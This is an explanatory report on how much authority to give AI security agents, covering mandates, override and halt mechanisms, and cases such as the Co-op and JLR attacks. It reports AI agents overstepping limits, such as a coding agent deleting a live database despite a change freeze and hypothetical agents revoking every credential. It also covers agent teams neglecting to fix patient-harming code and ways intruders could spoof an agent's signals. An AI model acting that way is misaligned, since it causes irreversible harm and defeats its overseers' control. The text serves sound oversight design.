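| Accountable person | Head of security |
| Who can stop the agent | Night analyst, duty manager or head of security |
| Expiry | 10:00 on the last Tuesday in March |
| Earlier review | A new model version, or more than 3% wrong isolations in at least 100 |

The numerical limits matter because an agent's errors tend to come in groups. If it mistakes a harmless software update for an attack, it may do so on every laptop that installs the update.

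### SecODD's permitted set and override probability

People can disagree afterwards about whether an action fell within a mandate written in ordinary language. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, define the boundary mathematically. They adapt an idea from self-driving cars, the operational design domain, which sets out the conditions in which a car may drive itself. Their version for cyber defence is:

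permitted set ⊆ assets × times × data sensitivity × responses

The right-hand side contains every combination of one asset class, one time window, one data sensitivity level and one response. With four asset classes, three time windows, three sensitivity levels and five responses, there are 180 combinations. The symbol ⊆ means that the permitted set is drawn from these combinations, and the agent may not act alone outside the permitted set.

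Choosing combinations is more precise than keeping four separate lists. A company may want its agent to isolate laptops but only slow down traffic to servers. If separate lists allowed laptops, servers, isolation and slowing, the agent could also isolate a server.

In Kang and colleagues' worked example, an agent may observe, raise alerts, slow traffic and isolate individual machines, but only on machines outside live production. It may not cancel credentials across the organisation. If it lacks current information about planned maintenance, it may only propose actions.

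The set of permitted actions can also widen in an emergency. For example, the agent could temporarily gain authority to isolate a production machine if there are strong signs of ransomware and a recent check found the system's components intact. This makes the mandate more useful during a serious attack, but the agent's widest authority then depends on signals that an intruder may be able to fake.

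The agent is always in one of four control states:

| State | What the agent may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory (s₀) | Propose actions for a person to approve | A playbook waits for an analyst |
| Reversible automated (s₁) | Act alone where the SOC can reverse the action within a set time | Quarantining one machine |
| High-impact automated (s₂) | Take serious actions that a person authorised beforehand, with a compulsory review afterwards | Freezing the account that a critical program uses |
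| Halt (s₃) | Almost nothing, because an operator or a safeguard has suspended it | The SOC suspects that someone has tampered with the agent |

Alarms, human overrides and failed software checks can each move the agent from one state to another. The last part of the model measures whether a person could intervene:

override probability = Pr(a qualified person can override within time τ, given the control state and the time of day)

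A SOC can estimate the chance that someone will stop an agent in time from its records of how fast people respond, whether the override channels work and who is on call. Suppose it holds 50 night drills with a ten-minute limit, and the duty manager stops the agent in time in 42 of them. The estimate is 84%, although with so few drills the true figure could be from about 71% to 92%.

The right time limit for a manager to intervene depends on the action. Ten minutes may be soon enough to reconnect a wrongly isolated laptop. But if the agent cancels every employee's credentials, work stops within seconds, and much of the harm will be done before a manager intervenes ten minutes later.

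People must also recognise an error before they can stop it, so they may fail to stop most errors even when the override probability is high. The analysts in Microsoft's trial rejected about 46% of the agent's false alarms. A duty manager who recognises 46% of errors and can intervene in time in 84% of cases will stop about 39% of errors.

Kang and colleagues test their framework on two invented failures and have no measurements from a working SOC. They describe their audit thresholds as defaults that each operator can change, so the model shows what a SOC should measure but not how high the override probability should be.

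### What to delegate

An organisation can decide whether an action belongs in the mandate by comparing the expected damage from acting at once with the expected damage from waiting for approval. Let p be the chance that the attack is real, D the damage a real attack does during the wait, W the damage a wrong action does, and r the share of wrong actions that a reviewer would stop.

If the agent acts at once, the company bears the full cost of every wrong action:

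expected cost of acting at once = (1 − p)W

If the agent waits, the company suffers the damage from delay whenever the attack is real, and still pays for the wrong actions that the reviewer approves:

expected cost of waiting = pD + (1 − p)(1 − r)W

Acting at once is cheaper, and the company should delegate, when:

pD > (1 − p)rW

The left side is the expected damage from delay, and the right side is the expected saving from review. Here are two cases with invented figures:

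| | Isolating a laptop | Revoking every credential |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the attack is real (p) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Damage while waiting (D) | £50,000 | £300,000 |
| Cost of a wrong action (W) | £500 | £5 million |
| Share of wrong actions stopped (r) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected damage from delay, pD | £45,000 | £270,000 |
| Expected saving from review, (1 − p)rW | £40 | £400,000 |
| Delegate? | Yes | No |

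The exact figures hardly matter for the laptop, because with the same costs, delegation would be worthwhile even if the chance of a real attack were 1%. Revoking every credential would be worth delegating only if that chance were above 93%.

The second result also depends on a reviewer who stops 80% of wrong actions, much more than reviewers in the trials did. At 46%, the saving from review falls to £230,000, and the rule favours delegation. The expected cost of delegation is still £500,000, but the cost of waiting has risen from £370,000 to £540,000 because the review is worse. The company would save more by improving the review than by removing it. It could also reduce D by answering requests faster, or reduce W by revoking only the credentials that the intruder has used.

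### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that reviewers approve every correct action. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people refused about 14% of legitimate requests even with the best display. If each such refusal lets the intruder do another £2 million of damage, this adds £252,000 to the expected cost of waiting, bringing it to £522,000. That is more than the £400,000 expected cost of revoking every credential without waiting, so revocation now passes the rule. The true addition is probably smaller, since an analyst who refuses at 2:40 can change their mind at 2:50 when more machines go down. Still, expected costs alone are a weak reason to keep a person in charge of mass revocation.

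Irreversible harm is a better reason. The rule treats a one-in-ten chance of losing £5 million as equivalent to a certain loss of £500,000, but a mid-sized manufacturer might not survive the larger loss. No amount of money can undo some losses, such as the destruction of the only copy of a log.

Ghanem calls reversibility the most important of five criteria for deciding how much autonomy to allow. Two of the others, consequence and time-criticality, correspond roughly to W and D. Under these criteria, an agent may isolate a production machine without human approval only if the organisation has tested a way to restore the machine automatically. Otherwise, a person must approve each isolation.

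The remaining two criteria are whether a check independent of the agent exists and whether an adversary can influence what the agent sees. Both affect how far anyone should trust p. An intruder who has learned what triggers an isolation could produce those signs on the security team's laptops. The agent would then report a high p and, under the rule, disconnect the people trying to stop the attack.

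The rule also counts only the company's own costs. If a wrong shutdown delays parts that a hospital has ordered, W excludes the hospital's loss unless the manufacturer has to pay for it. Adding outsiders' losses to W corrects the sum, but the outsiders still have not agreed to bear the risk and cannot withdraw the mandate.

People still have to find the agent's mistakes among the actions that pass. Ghanem predicts that when there are many actions, auditing a sample will catch more errors than approving each one, because tired approvers stop looking. Nobody has tested this hypothesis in a SOC. An audit also finds errors only after the agent has acted, which is tolerable if the action affected a laptop but too late if it deleted a backup.

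### How organisations grant authority now

At US Army Cyber Command, which operates, defends and attacks networks for the Army, a governance board decides task by task what AI agents may do without human intervention. Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, reports that personnel watch an agent perform routine tasks before the board decides. Each agent has the same work role as a human member of staff and is trained for it.

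For now the command gives none of them that freedom. Its head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that all work was "safeguarded human-in-the-loop" while the command learned. Every team of agents checks in with its human team daily. Eubank also said that an agent did in two days what took a support officer six months, which is why the command might want to loosen control. Ceder gives no error rates or criteria for the board's decisions, so the board is an example of how to organise the choice more than evidence that the choices are good.

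*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) is more restrictive. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency released it on 1 May with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand (CISA, 2026). It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also recommends increasing an agent's independence in stages and reducing it again after failures.

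The agencies also want a person to approve any high-impact action beforehand. The system's designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, because an agent that could classify its own actions as low-risk could decide for itself which ones need no approval. Ghanem similarly allows only people to change the envelope.

Isolating one laptop fits this advice, but revoking every credential does not. The agencies' position differs from the delegation rule when the agent is very confident. If p rose to 0.95, the rule would favour delegating mass revocation, by £285,000 to £200,000, but the agencies would still require approval. Their position is safer for this action because a small error in p reverses the result and the costs the rule omits are largest here.

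### When the limits go out of date

A laptop that belonged to one person in March may be running the warehouse's shipping-label software by June, but the agent can still isolate it if nobody updates the mandate. Planned work causes the same problem. One of Kang and colleagues' hypothetical failures begins with a migration that the permitted set did not cover.

Zeltser's remedy is to give every grant an expiry date. After that date, any authority above level 2 drops to level 2 until the accountable person renews it on the basis of the agent's recent record. The agent then needs approval even to read data it used to read alone, an inconvenience Zeltser intends to prompt a quick decision. A grant that expires at midnight on a Saturday could leave the night analyst handling these approvals in the middle of an intrusion, so the manufacturer's sample mandate expires on a Tuesday morning. A new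 model version should also trigger a review of the grant, because the agent earned its authority with the old version.

Software can keep using an old permission after people have changed the mandate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about systems that check permissions only at start-up, because an attacker who takes over one component can exploit the outdated approval. They recommend checking permissions at every request and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when an agent needs them.

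A written limit alone does not restrain an agent. Ghanem recounts a 2025 trial in which a coding agent deleted a live database even though its user had declared a freeze on changes. The vendor responded by separating development data from live data, improving ways to reverse changes and adding a planning-only mode. Zeltser would likewise remove an agent's permission to delete emails permanently, and have the email system hold each deletion until a person approves it.

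An agent that works under several mandates should have a separate identity for each. With a single identity, the agent would hold every permission at once, and the loosest mandate would in effect apply to all its work. If neither the software nor a manual check can enforce a limit, Zeltser would lower the agent's authority to a level the organisation can enforce.

Some of these lapses are easy to measure. Zeltser suggests tracking overdue renewals, renewals without evidence, delays in applying a change, incidents that arise from granted authority, and mismatches between the written grant and the actual permission. An auditor can look for mismatches by having the agent attempt a forbidden action on a test machine, since a paper review alone may miss changes made to the system after the mandate was written.

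### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

SecODD's permitted set applies to each action separately. If it allows the agent to disconnect one order-processing server, it also allows the second, third and fourth, after which the factory cannot ship anything. The mandate therefore needs running totals as well as a list of permitted actions. A limit for each incident is not enough, because an agent that opens six incidents for one intrusion could isolate thirty laptops under a limit of five. The manufacturer's daily limit of ten prevents this, provided all its agents share the same count.

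Zeltser's rule for a single command that does two things is to apply the lower of the two levels. If an agent may change a setting on its own but needs approval to send messages, a command that changes the setting and notifies a supplier needs approval. This rule does not catch a harmful sequence of separate commands, each of which the agent may run.

Two agents can also do together what neither may do alone. An agent that may write a message but not send it could pass the draft to another that may send it. Zeltser's principle is that delegation cannot expand authority. Giving each agent a separate identity is not enough to enforce this, because the system also has to check what the first agent may do before the second acts for it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would also forbid agents to delegate without approval unless the system records the chain of permissions and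 sets an expiry time for each permission.

They further suggest a second agent that checks new tasks against policy before the first carries them out. Ghanem's work gives a reason for caution, because two agents built on the same or similar models may miss the same things. Ghanem proposes measuring this with a ratio:

coincident-failure ratio = checker's miss rate on the first agent's own errors ÷ checker's miss rate on errors from elsewhere

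If the checker misses 10% of planted errors but 30% of the first agent's own, a SOC that tested it only on planted errors would underestimate how often it misses the agent's errors by a factor of three. A simple counter that blocks the eleventh isolation of the day doesn't have this problem, but it can enforce only limits that somebody thought to write down.

### Command in name only

In *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) describe how command becomes an empty role in military organisations. As systems become more autonomous, human authority moves from the moment of action to earlier decisions about design and authorisation. A system's good record then encourages people to defer to it, and responsibility spreads over everyone who helped build or approve it.

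Annett and Giordano argue that the risk comes from weaker human engagement and not from autonomy alone. They propose compulsory reviews and fixed points at which a person must intervene, but their essay does not test this model. The experiments on approval fatigue make it plausible that people drift towards deferring to the AI, but they also suggest that a compulsory review can become a formality.

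Assigning specific duties makes it easier to detect when someone is in command only on paper. Britain's NCSC wants organisations to decide before deployment who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Ghanem adds that the owner should be independent of the team that builds or runs the agent, since that team has an interest in the agent's success. A company can then ask the owner what the agent may do today and when they last refused it something, and an owner who cannot answer is not really in command.

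Kang and colleagues apply a similar test to the people watching the agent, writing that "a dashboard is not oversight" unless a qualified person can understand an action and override it in time. They also require that an operator can halt the agent through at least two independent channels, and that the halt reduces what the agent can do.

The channels have to be independent because an intrusion can disable one of them. If the duty manager stops the agent through the company's normal login system, an intruder who controls that system can lock the manager out. The agent could also lock the manager out by revoking every credential. The manufacturer therefore needs an emergency account outside the normal login system, or a way to cut the agent's network connection by hand. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC's interim advice of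 August 2026 recommends being able to halt agents immediately, if necessary by cutting their access to the network and to the model that runs them.

Ghanem gives a further reason to keep the power to stop the system outside it. An attacker who has corrupted the model may have corrupted every check that relies on it, so only a halt that does not depend on the model will still work. A simple automatic monitor could trigger the halt, but a person has to set its thresholds and answer for them.

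A SOC learns whether its halt works by using it in drills. Ghanem would record how long each halt takes and compare that with the time available before serious harm. Kang and colleagues would also rehearse reversing the agent's actions. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, they would suspend the agent's authority for automated actions until it passes a new test.

The drills should include what happens after an operator stops the agent. If it has isolated three of seven infected machines, the intruder still has four, and the analysts need to know which ones. Stopping the agent without handing its work over to the analysts could leave the company worse off than letting it finish.

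### Responsibility spread over many agents

A SOC may divide its work among several agents, so that one investigates, another isolates machines and a third changes firewall rules. Each can stay within its mandate while nobody checks whether the factory they protect still works. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe the same problem in payments, where separate decisions by planning, retrieval and execution agents can together produce a mistake. Scattered logs then make it hard to find the cause. The agencies recommend keeping a common log of all exchanges between agents and clearly assigning responsibility for errors.

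*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) measured how dividing work among agents changes what they do. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000, but it was impossible to meet both targets. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model.

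With Claude Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate of the team's programs was about 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's behaviour alone, or in one team task, is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in another team.

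The sepsis teams were less likely to test the whole program on real data, to discover that it would harm patients, and, when they did discover this, to try to fix it. Together these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, after the finding that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. The explanation fitted less well in the recommender task, where the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

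Several obvious remedies failed on the sepsis task. Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not close it either, and neither did requiring coders to report concerns to the project manager. A group chat helped some models.

In the most reliable remedy, the project manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing the work, and made one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought teams back to the single agent's level or better on the sepsis task. It also worked for most models on the recommender task, though a gap of 8 points remained for Claude Opus 4.6.

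For the manufacturer, this would mean giving all its agents the same statement of what must keep running, and making one agent responsible for checking the combined effect of their actions. The evidence for this in a SOC is indirect. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on programming and consulting tasks, with no intruder trying to mislead the agents.

The safety lead in the experiments could also change anything in the project. On a company's network, an agent with that much access would be a valuable target for an intruder. A SOC could instead give the lead only the power to block or pause other agents' actions, but the experiments did not test this limited role. The lead would also need its own mandate, with a human owner who can explain its decisions to the board and switch it off.

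## Containment across a whole organisation

The manufacturer's mandate lets its agent isolate up to five office laptops in one incident. If the intruder has copied an administrator's password, isolating laptops will not keep them out of the servers, and somebody has to decide how much more of the company's network to cut off.

The table lists five steps, from narrowest to widest reach. The times are rough estimates for a company of 2,000 people. They assume a false alarm, so the company can reconnect everything without cleaning it first.

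| What the defender cuts off | What stops working | How to undo it | Time to undo | Oversight that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | One person's work, or whatever a server provides | Reconnect it from the security console | Minutes for a laptop, perhaps hours for a server | Human in command for laptops, human in the loop for servers |
| One account | Everything a person or program does with it | Check who is asking, then restore it | Minutes to an hour | Human in command for ordinary staff, human in the loop for administrators and programs |
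| A network segment | Its services, and others that depend on them | Restore the connections and restart what failed | Hours | Human in the loop, with an approver who knows the services |
| Every credential | All logins, possibly including the defenders' own | Issue new credentials after identity checks | Days | Human in the loop, with two approvers |
| The whole organisation | Production, orders, email and links to suppliers | Reconnect systems in order of dependence | Days to weeks | A named executive decides, with a deputy always on call |

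The second row separates people from programs because many programs log in with their own accounts. Suspending a clerk's account stops one person's work, while suspending the order system's account stops all orders.

Restoring accounts also gives an intruder an opportunity. Rob Elsey, chief digital information officer of the Co-op, a British retailer, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that an intruder had impersonated an employee and answered enough security questions to have the account reset (*Oral evidence*, 2025). If the manufacturer revoked all 2,000 employees' credentials, and each identity check took ten minutes, a help desk of ten people would need 33 hours of continuous work to restore everyone's access. Tired staff might rush the checks, which would help an impostor.

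When the alarm is real, every step takes longer to undo, because the company must first remove whatever the intruder left behind. Disconnection stops an intruder from sending new commands, but ransomware that is already running can continue to encrypt the files on a disconnected machine. Disconnection may also cut off the analysts who work from home.

A person should order the two largest steps, which requires someone with that authority to be reachable at any hour. A board can authorise the duty manager in advance to disconnect the company under stated conditions, much as a mandate authorises an agent.

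### The Co-op closes one zone

Over a week, the Co-op expanded its response to the 2025 attack from one account to a whole zone of its network. The narrowest steps were automatic, and people took the wider ones.

| When | What the Co-op cut off | Who or what acted |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 25 April, within minutes | Some activities of one account | Automatic defences |
| The next 12 to 24 hours | More accounts | Security staff |
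| Sunday 27 April | Remote access to its systems | Elsey's team |
| Thursday 1 May | Connections to known malicious addresses | Automatic defences |
| By Friday 2 May | All communication within one zone | Elsey's team |

Software inside the network was trying to contact the attackers' website, as it would to download ransomware. The defences recognised and blocked the addresses, but there were about 4,000 attempts a minute and Elsey's team could not be sure that every malicious address was on the list, so it closed the zone. The team then found that the intrusion had spread to several of the network's main controllers. It held the block for about a week while it rebuilt some 40 key systems, and restored service after about 14 days.

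The shops, online business and payment systems were on separate parts of the network and kept running. Depots went back to slower manual processes. The legal services business stopped taking new work because Elsey's team had locked the login methods its staff used. Managers also had to work out how to prioritise shops in the Highlands and islands, where customers may have no other shop nearby.

Co-op (2026) estimates that restricting its own systems directly reduced revenue by £285 million and profit by £107 million. The restrictions prevented the attackers from deploying ransomware. Marks & Spencer, which suffered a ransomware attack at about the same time, lost an estimated £300 million or more, according to *Everyone has a plan until you get punched in the face*, a blog post by the security company CovertSwarm. This makes Co-op's decision look sensible, but the two retailers differ too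 much for the comparison to prove it.

The attackers still copied members' names, contact details and dates of birth, and closing the zone earlier might have prevented that. But in the first minutes the Co-op knew only that one account was behaving abnormally. Dominic Kendal-Ward, its general counsel, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the company faces cyber-attacks every week. An agent allowed to close a zone on so little evidence would probably do so often, at great expense.

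The Co-op's leaders had rehearsed this scenario. Kendal-Ward thought the most useful preparation had been settling how to make decisions under pressure, because nobody can predict which system an attack will affect.

### Jaguar Land Rover shuts down everything

The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR, 2025) said in its November results that its first action in response to a cyber incident was to shut down all its global systems. Early on Monday 1 September 2025, staff at its Halewood plant received an email telling them not to come to work, according to The Record's *Jaguar Land Rover ‘severely disrupted’ by cybersecurity incident*. The next day, JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) confirmed that the company had proactively shut down its systems.

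JLR restarted manufacturing in phases from 8 October, more than five weeks after the email to Halewood. Production returned to normal only by mid-November, and the company needed more time to distribute the cars around the world (JLR, 2026).

The company recorded £196 million in costs from the attack in the quarter to September. evo's *Jaguar Land Rover losses continue post cyber attack* reports a further £64 million in the next quarter, when revenue was 39% lower than a year earlier. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* reports that the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that classifies cyber incidents, estimated the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion and counted more than 5,000 other organisations affected. JLR arranged £500 million of financing so that qualifying suppliers could be paid sooner.

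These figures combine the cost of the attack with the cost of the response. JLR said it "initiated" the production stoppages, but nobody can say how much the intruders would have destroyed if the company had left its systems running.

JLR's first statement and November results do not name the person who ordered the shutdown or state how long the decision took. Its parent company, Tata Motors, told MPs that JLR was "fully empowered to take decisions", according to a summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Tata relating to the impact of the cyber attack* (2025). This places the decision within JLR, but outsiders cannot tell whether the chief executive weighed the options or the security team followed a prepared plan.

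An AI agent could have sent the shutdown commands in seconds, but there is no evidence that it could have made the restart much shorter. If finding an executive takes an hour, the delay is about 0.1% of the 37 days that JLR's factories were closed. Waiting that hour makes sense unless the intruder is likely to do damage comparable to the closure in that time, and a company can prepare for that case by authorising somebody on duty to order a shutdown.

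### What products already do without asking

Many companies have already delegated the smaller steps to software. Microsoft's automatic attack disruption, part of its Defender security products, combines signals from email, accounts and machines to identify attacks in progress. When the confidence level of a detection is high enough, it can disable an account or make other protected machines block connections from a suspect machine. Customers can exempt particular accounts and machines, and their analysts can reverse its actions.

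Unlike a mandate, which permits only what someone has written down, such a list of exemptions leaves anything that someone forgot to write down open to automatic containment. If the manufacturer adds a new warehouse server and nobody exempts it, the software may disconnect it.

Companies that hire an outside SOC can decide when they sign up how much authority to give it. The security firm Sophos, for example, has offered one mode in which its analysts consult the customer before they act and another in which they act first and report afterwards. In the second mode, the customer is in command only if it understood what it was authorising and can withdraw that authority, even at night.

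The performance figures for these products come from the companies that sell them, so they deserve caution. Bono's trial of Microsoft's email agent did not test automatic containment. A vendor's accuracy figure can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose a product correctly isolates 990 laptops and wrongly isolates ten servers. Its accuracy is 99%, but it has caused ten server outages. If the vendor counts only the actions that customers reverse, it will miss the mistakes that nobody noticed.

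A buyer can ask the vendor for its definition of an error and for separate error rates for laptops, servers and program accounts. The buyer can also run the product in a mode that only recommends actions and check those recommendations against its own records. This measures false alarms on the buyer's network, including those caused by backups and planned maintenance.

### A data migration that looks like ransomware

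Kang and colleagues work through two imaginary failures to test SecODD, their framework for limiting what defensive agents may do. In the first, a company is carrying out a planned data migration, and an agent detects mass renaming of files on an important application server. Because ransomware often renames files as it encrypts them, the agent disconnects the server, ends its sessions and freezes the account that the server's application uses. This disrupts a service that customers use.

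In their audit, the logs are complete, a qualified person could have overridden the agent in time, and the agent's action can be reversed. The only failure is that the agent's set of permitted actions did not account for the migration. Customers still lost the service, because an override can only shorten an outage that has already begun.

An approval gate would have prevented this failure only if the reviewer had known about the migration. A night analyst who saw only thousands of renamed files would probably approve the disconnection. If the request also showed the company's calendar of planned changes, the analyst could call the person running the migration. But in a real ransomware attack, the malware would keep encrypting files during that call.

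A better mandate would have prevented the outage without slowing the response to other alerts. Kang and colleagues would limit the agent to proposing actions whenever it lacks current information about planned changes. They would also require two independent signs of ransomware before containment, and suspend the agent's authority after repeated false alarms on the same kind of important system.

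The two signs have to be independent specifically during a migration. Suppose each appears falsely in 2% of migrations. If they are independent, both will appear in only 0.04%. But mass renaming and heavy disk activity are both normal effects of moving files, so they will usually appear together. A known malicious program would be a more useful second sign.

An intruder can also exploit the fallback by cutting the agent off from the change calendar or entering a false migration in it, either of which can stop the agent from acting alone. Loss of access to the calendar should therefore alert a person at once.

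Two features of SecODD make this failure more likely. Its emergency rule can temporarily let an agent isolate a live system when there are strong signs of ransomware, so the misleading file activity could give the agent this wider authority. Kang and colleagues also place this agent in the state for reversible actions, although their example of a high-impact action is freezing an account that a critical program uses. Under Zeltser's rule for combined commands, the strictest limit on any of the three actions would apply to all of them.

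### A clock fault that locks everyone out

The second failure concerns the six-digit codes that many people use, along with a password, to log in. A phone and a server share a secret key, and each calculates the code from the key and the time:

code = f(secret key, number of 30-second intervals since a fixed date)

The two codes match only if the clocks roughly agree. Many servers also accept the code from the interval before or after, to allow for slow typing. Even with that tolerance, a server whose clock is wrong by a minute or more will reject every correct code.

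In the scenario, maintenance disturbs the clocks and many logins fail at once. The agent mistakes the failures for credential stuffing, in which attackers try large numbers of stolen passwords. It has delegated authority to revoke every credential in the organisation, and it does so before referring the matter to a person.

Kang and colleagues find four gaps. The agent received no signal that maintenance was under way, nobody had tested it on a clock fault, the referral came too late, and there was no limit on how many accounts the agent could affect. They would remove mass revocation from the agent's authority and require approval from both the SOC supervisor and the person responsible for the login system.

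An approval gate would probably have worked here, because the second approver is likely to know about maintenance on the login system. There is also less reason to hurry than in the first scenario, because failed logins are evidence that intruders are trying to get in but mostly failing.

The gate has a weak point, since the approvers may need working codes to log in to it. In this scenario, a lockout would do no harm because it would only delay the revocation. In a real attack, the defenders would be unable to act unless their emergency accounts work without the company's clocks.

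A better mandate would also have prevented the lockout. Kang and colleagues would make the agent switch to proposing actions, or stop altogether, whenever there is a clock problem or a maintenance notice. It could then use narrower measures, such as slowing login attempts, blocking the sources of suspicious attempts or holding selected accounts. They also suggest asking users for more proof of identity, but this would fail for the same reason if the proof were another time-based code. A limit of 20 accounts would have left 99% of the manufacturer's 2,000 employees able to try again once someone corrected the clock.

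### When one vendor's error reaches everyone

A company's own limits do not bind the vendors whose software it installs. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update for Falcon, software that watches customers' machines for intrusions. The update made Falcon try to read a 21st value when it had only 20, which crashed Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines.

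CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Many of the crashed machines could not start properly to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand, one at a time. The outage disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals, and led to lawsuits.

No AI system took a containment decision in this outage, and Kang and colleagues cite it only to show that a defensive tool can cause a service failure. It is relevant to AI containment because a single error spread so far. Imperial College London's *The UK Cyber Growth Action Plan Brochure* says more generally that organisations with similar systems share weaknesses, so one poorly tested patch can have global consequences.

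The same could happen with an agent. Suppose 10,000 companies use the same one, and each limits it to isolating ten machines a day. If a new version of the model mistakes a common software update for an attack, the agent could isolate 100,000 machines in a day without exceeding any company's limit. Each head of security would see ten mistakes, and only the vendor could see the pattern quickly. A vendor can reduce this risk by releasing each version to a few customers first, as CrowdStrike began doing after the outage for the type of update that caused it. A customer can insist on choosing when it receives a new version.

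### Why defence is harder to automate

In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon argues for caution about defensive agents. He begins with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake that "all defensive problems are political problems", while attackers' problems are technical. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, lists the NCSC's examples of what holds defenders back: finding the money to replace an old server, agreeing on a time to install patches, and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody is certain what it might break.

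AI does not remove these obstacles, because they concern priorities and who takes the blame. But Flake's maxim supports human approval much better for wide containment steps than for narrow ones. Closing a network zone requires a choice between the interests of different parts of the business. Isolating an infected laptop has a fairly clear result and affects one person, and the Co-op's software restricted a suspicious account without a meeting.

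Martin reports that Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses of defensive AI, such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts, and improving security in the traditional way in the meantime.

MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) supports that advice with a historical example. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware spread by itself between networks and reached an estimated 3 to 16 million computers without using AI. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw two months earlier, so prompt patching would have protected more machines than a faster response. But WannaCry always used the same route, whereas an agent that tries another way in when the first is closed leaves more work for containment.

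### Who commands the Cyber Shield?

The British government is planning defensive AI agents on a national scale. The NCSC is developing the programme, called Cyber Shield, with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and published an outline in July 2026. "Red" agents would look for weaknesses in networks and "blue" agents would defend them. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that the plan has no timeline and needs fully autonomous repair of vulnerabilities, which does not yet exist. Testing is to begin with defenders in government and critical sectors.

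The outline describes more than one line of command. According to Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, the agents must be able to run national operations on behalf of the UK or work under the authority of individual organisations. Their owners, government bodies or regulators would set their limits. Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* describes agents that detect and contain breaches under the control of "their owners". If the NCSC supplied an agent to a water company, the agent and the network might have different owners.

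Three possible arrangements give the manufacturer different amounts of control. In the simplest, the manufacturer runs a blue agent itself under its own mandate, and its head of security is in command regardless of who built the agent.

Agents in different organisations may share what they find. An agent at a bank might report a malicious address, and a manufacturer's agent might block it within seconds. The manufacturer's head of security still controls what its agent may do, but has little control over the evidence the agent acts on. A mistaken report, or one planted by an intruder, could lead to the same wrong action in many organisations.

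The third is national action from outside the network. The NCSC's example is blocking known malicious domains (website addresses). If attackers have taken over the website of one of the manufacturer's suppliers, a national block might protect thousands of companies but also stop the manufacturer from ordering parts. The manufacturer's head of security could not reverse the block, so the national body would need someone on duty with the power to grant exceptions.

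For agents inside an operator's network, the safest rule would be to let the national body tighten the operator's limits but not loosen them. The operator should also be able to halt the agent without asking the national body first. The NCSC generally lacks a water company's knowledge of which pumps can be spared. However, a slow or mistaken operator could leave open a route for an attack to reach others. If Parliament wants the state to be able to override an operator in such cases, it should specify when, and who answers for the damage.

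Some practitioners doubt that speed is the main problem. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio told Computer Weekly that old infrastructure and slow patching will prevent defence from operating at machine speed. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse pointed to weak passwords and poorly configured systems. Both concerns bear on containment, because an agent that lacks an accurate list of an operator's systems cannot predict what will stop working when it disconnects one.

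### Hospitals and industrial plants

In a hospital, disconnecting the wrong machine can delay treatment. A 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, cost £32.7 million and was linked to at least one patient's death, according to NCSC figures that CovertSwarm cites. A defender who disconnected the same laboratory would interrupt the same tests as the attackers did.

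A SOC analyst can see that a laboratory computer is infected but not which patients are waiting for its results. Approval to isolate the computer should therefore come from both the SOC and someone responsible for patient care. If the clinician does not answer, the agent could block only the computer's internet access, as with the manufacturer's file server. The infection could still spread, but the hospital can reduce that risk by limiting beforehand what the computer can reach.

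Factories and power plants have a similar problem with operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Disconnecting a control-room screen may leave a pump running while its operators can no longer see the pressure. Switching everything off is not always safe either, because a furnace or chemical reactor may need an orderly shutdown. Isolating a machine can therefore cause harm even if the agent can reconnect it later.

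In December 2025 the American and Australian cyber agencies, with partners including the NCSC, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They advise operators of industrial plants to keep people responsible for safety, to build in ways for AI to fail safely, and not to rely on large language models for safety decisions.

In a hospital, the agencies' general advice to use AI agents only for low-risk tasks would rule out letting an agent disconnect equipment used in patient care. The NCSC's interim guidance of August 2026 recommends that an organisation first work out how much autonomy an agent needs, according to the technology news site DIGIT. A hospital's agent may need authority to isolate office laptops, but for a machine on a ward it may only need to raise an alarm.

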